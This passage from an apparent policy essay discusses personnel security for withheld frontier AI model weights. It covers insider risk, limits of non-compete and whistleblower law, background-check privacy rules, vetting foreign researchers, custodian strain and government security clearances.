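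Insiders are one of the weak points. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 protections because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company was less frank in 2025, when it mainly argued that such insiders added little to the risk.

Thiergart and colleagues hope companies will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. If a hold began in 2026, even the earlier date would come about two years into it. By then, 245 people in the working example would have left their posts, and the developer could not apply the new vetting to them. A developer that expects to withhold a model in 2029 has a reason to begin vetting in 2027.

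### Control over people who have left

The law limits what a developer can demand of a former custodian. California has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, and since 2024 a state law has extended this to agreements signed elsewhere. A frontier company in San Francisco therefore can't stop an engineer from moving to a competitor, though it can still enforce confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets. English courts, by contrast, will enforce a reasonable non-compete.

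The ban on non-competes matters less for the weights than it may seem. A non-compete would slow the spread of algorithmic insights to rival companies and might persuade some custodians to stay, but it would do little against an intelligence service, which doesn't need to hire anyone openly. Rules requiring former custodians to report foreign approaches, return every document and attend a yearly interview would help more. A developer could pay them to accept these duties. The cost would depend heavily on the type of hold, since eight custodians leave in four years in the sealed example, while ninety people leave the fifty employee posts in the working example, although some of them stay with the company.

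Whistleblower law also limits how small a developer can keep the pool. California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Federal trade-secret law also gives people immunity for confidentially telling the government or a lawyer about a suspected crime. A developer therefore can't bar everyone from telling a regulator about a withheld model, and it shouldn't want to, because secrecy can hide negligence as well as protect the weights. A useful warning seldom needs to include where the weights are stored or who holds the keys. If the developer and the regulator agree on a secure channel in advance, a report may add one or two officials to the pool, whereas a frustrated employee who goes to the press may make the information public.

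Privacy law can limit how a developer screens people before giving them access. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. He has a point, since a foreign agent who read the report would learn what the company had missed. But if the report were withheld, an innocent applicant whom the investigator had confused with somebody else would never find out why they weren't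 hired.

### Should foreign researchers have access?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until companies objected.

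The main argument for restricting foreign staff is that a government can pressure them by threatening relatives who live under its control. RAND's list of attacks includes arresting a target's family. Even a loyal employee may give in to such threats. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee also counts as an export to that person's country. An unreleased model can produce such technology on request, so a company has a legal reason to be cautious even with foreign employees it trusts.

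But American AI depends on these people. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Another survey found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. If American companies turn them away, some will work for the rivals those companies want to protect their models from. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Klaus Fuchs was foreign-born.

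A blanket ban could also make the pool larger. If twenty of the fifty employees in the example were foreign and the developer replaced them all in a day, the pool would gain twenty newcomers while still including the twenty people they replaced, some of them angry. That is nearly a year's normal turnover in those posts.

American law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and in many cases by citizenship, with exceptions for certain government security requirements. A company that sets its own nationality rule therefore has a much weaker defence than one that follows a government order.

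Just Security proposes to judge people by their contacts and conduct, and to vet them more closely the more harm their access could do. For most employees, the developer would check only immigration status and official sanctions lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contact with foreign officials. The few who could move the weights would undergo something close to a government investigation, followed by continuous checks. This seems the best of the available approaches, but it wouldn't settle every case. Chinese nationals might still need individual export licences for some work, and a policy of refusing them certain military technology might exclude them from weapons-related tests entirely. The dispute is smaller for a sealed hold, because a developer choosing ten custodians can be very selective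 without excluding anyone from research.

### The strain of guarding one secret for years

A custodian at SenL-5 would accept monitoring, repeated interviews, restrictions on other work and a duty to report foreign travel to look after a file that may never leave its vault. Nobody appears to have studied how AI staff would cope with years of this. American nuclear missile crews are a rough parallel, since they spend long shifts in charge of weapons they hope never to use. In 2014 the Air Force implicated more than 90 launch officers at a base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests, and its leaders blamed a culture in which officers felt anything below a perfect score would damage their careers.

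Harsh rules can weaken the protection they are meant to provide. People may hide mistakes, debts or an awkward conversation with a stranger if they would lose their job for reporting them. They may also leave. If strict conditions doubled annual turnover among the ten custodians from 20 to 40 per cent, sixteen newcomers would join over four years instead of eight. Long tenures carry a different risk, because someone who has done the same quiet job for six years may stop checking a colleague's work. Limited terms with a planned move to another respected post might be easier to bear, though they would make the pool slightly larger.

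### What would government clearances add?

A company can check public records, call referees and ask direct questions. A government can also search intelligence files, including what it knows about foreign officers and the people they meet. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, whereas lying on a company's copy of the form may only get the applicant dismissed. A government programme could also help with the legal problems. Officials could give the company only a recommendation about access rather than the sensitive information itself, as Just Security suggests, and the programme might qualify for the exceptions in discrimination law.

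The US government already involves private employers in vetting. Nevo cites Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules that require power companies to vet people before they enter nuclear plants unescorted. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help that security agencies could offer willing AI companies. Nevo also recommends small, highly secure government facilities that could take in a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Such a facility would suit a sealed hold well, but its guards and administrators would join the pool.

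Clearances are slow, so higher turnover leaves more posts without a fully cleared holder. In the working example, 22 or 23 new people enter the fifty employee posts each year. If each investigation lasts six months, about eleven of the fifty posts at any time are either empty or held by someone with provisional access. The sealed hold replaces only two of its ten custodians a year, so on average one post would be affected.

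Clearances don't guarantee loyalty either, as Herbig's study of American spies showed. Cleared Americans have rarely spied, but nobody knows how much of that is due to vetting.

Citizenship is the hardest problem with requiring security clearances. The United States normally grants them only to its own citizens, and non-citizens can get at most limited access in exceptional cases. A clearance requirement would be inconvenient for ten custodians of a sealed model, but extending it to everybody who uses the model in a working hold would exclude many of the researchers who built it.
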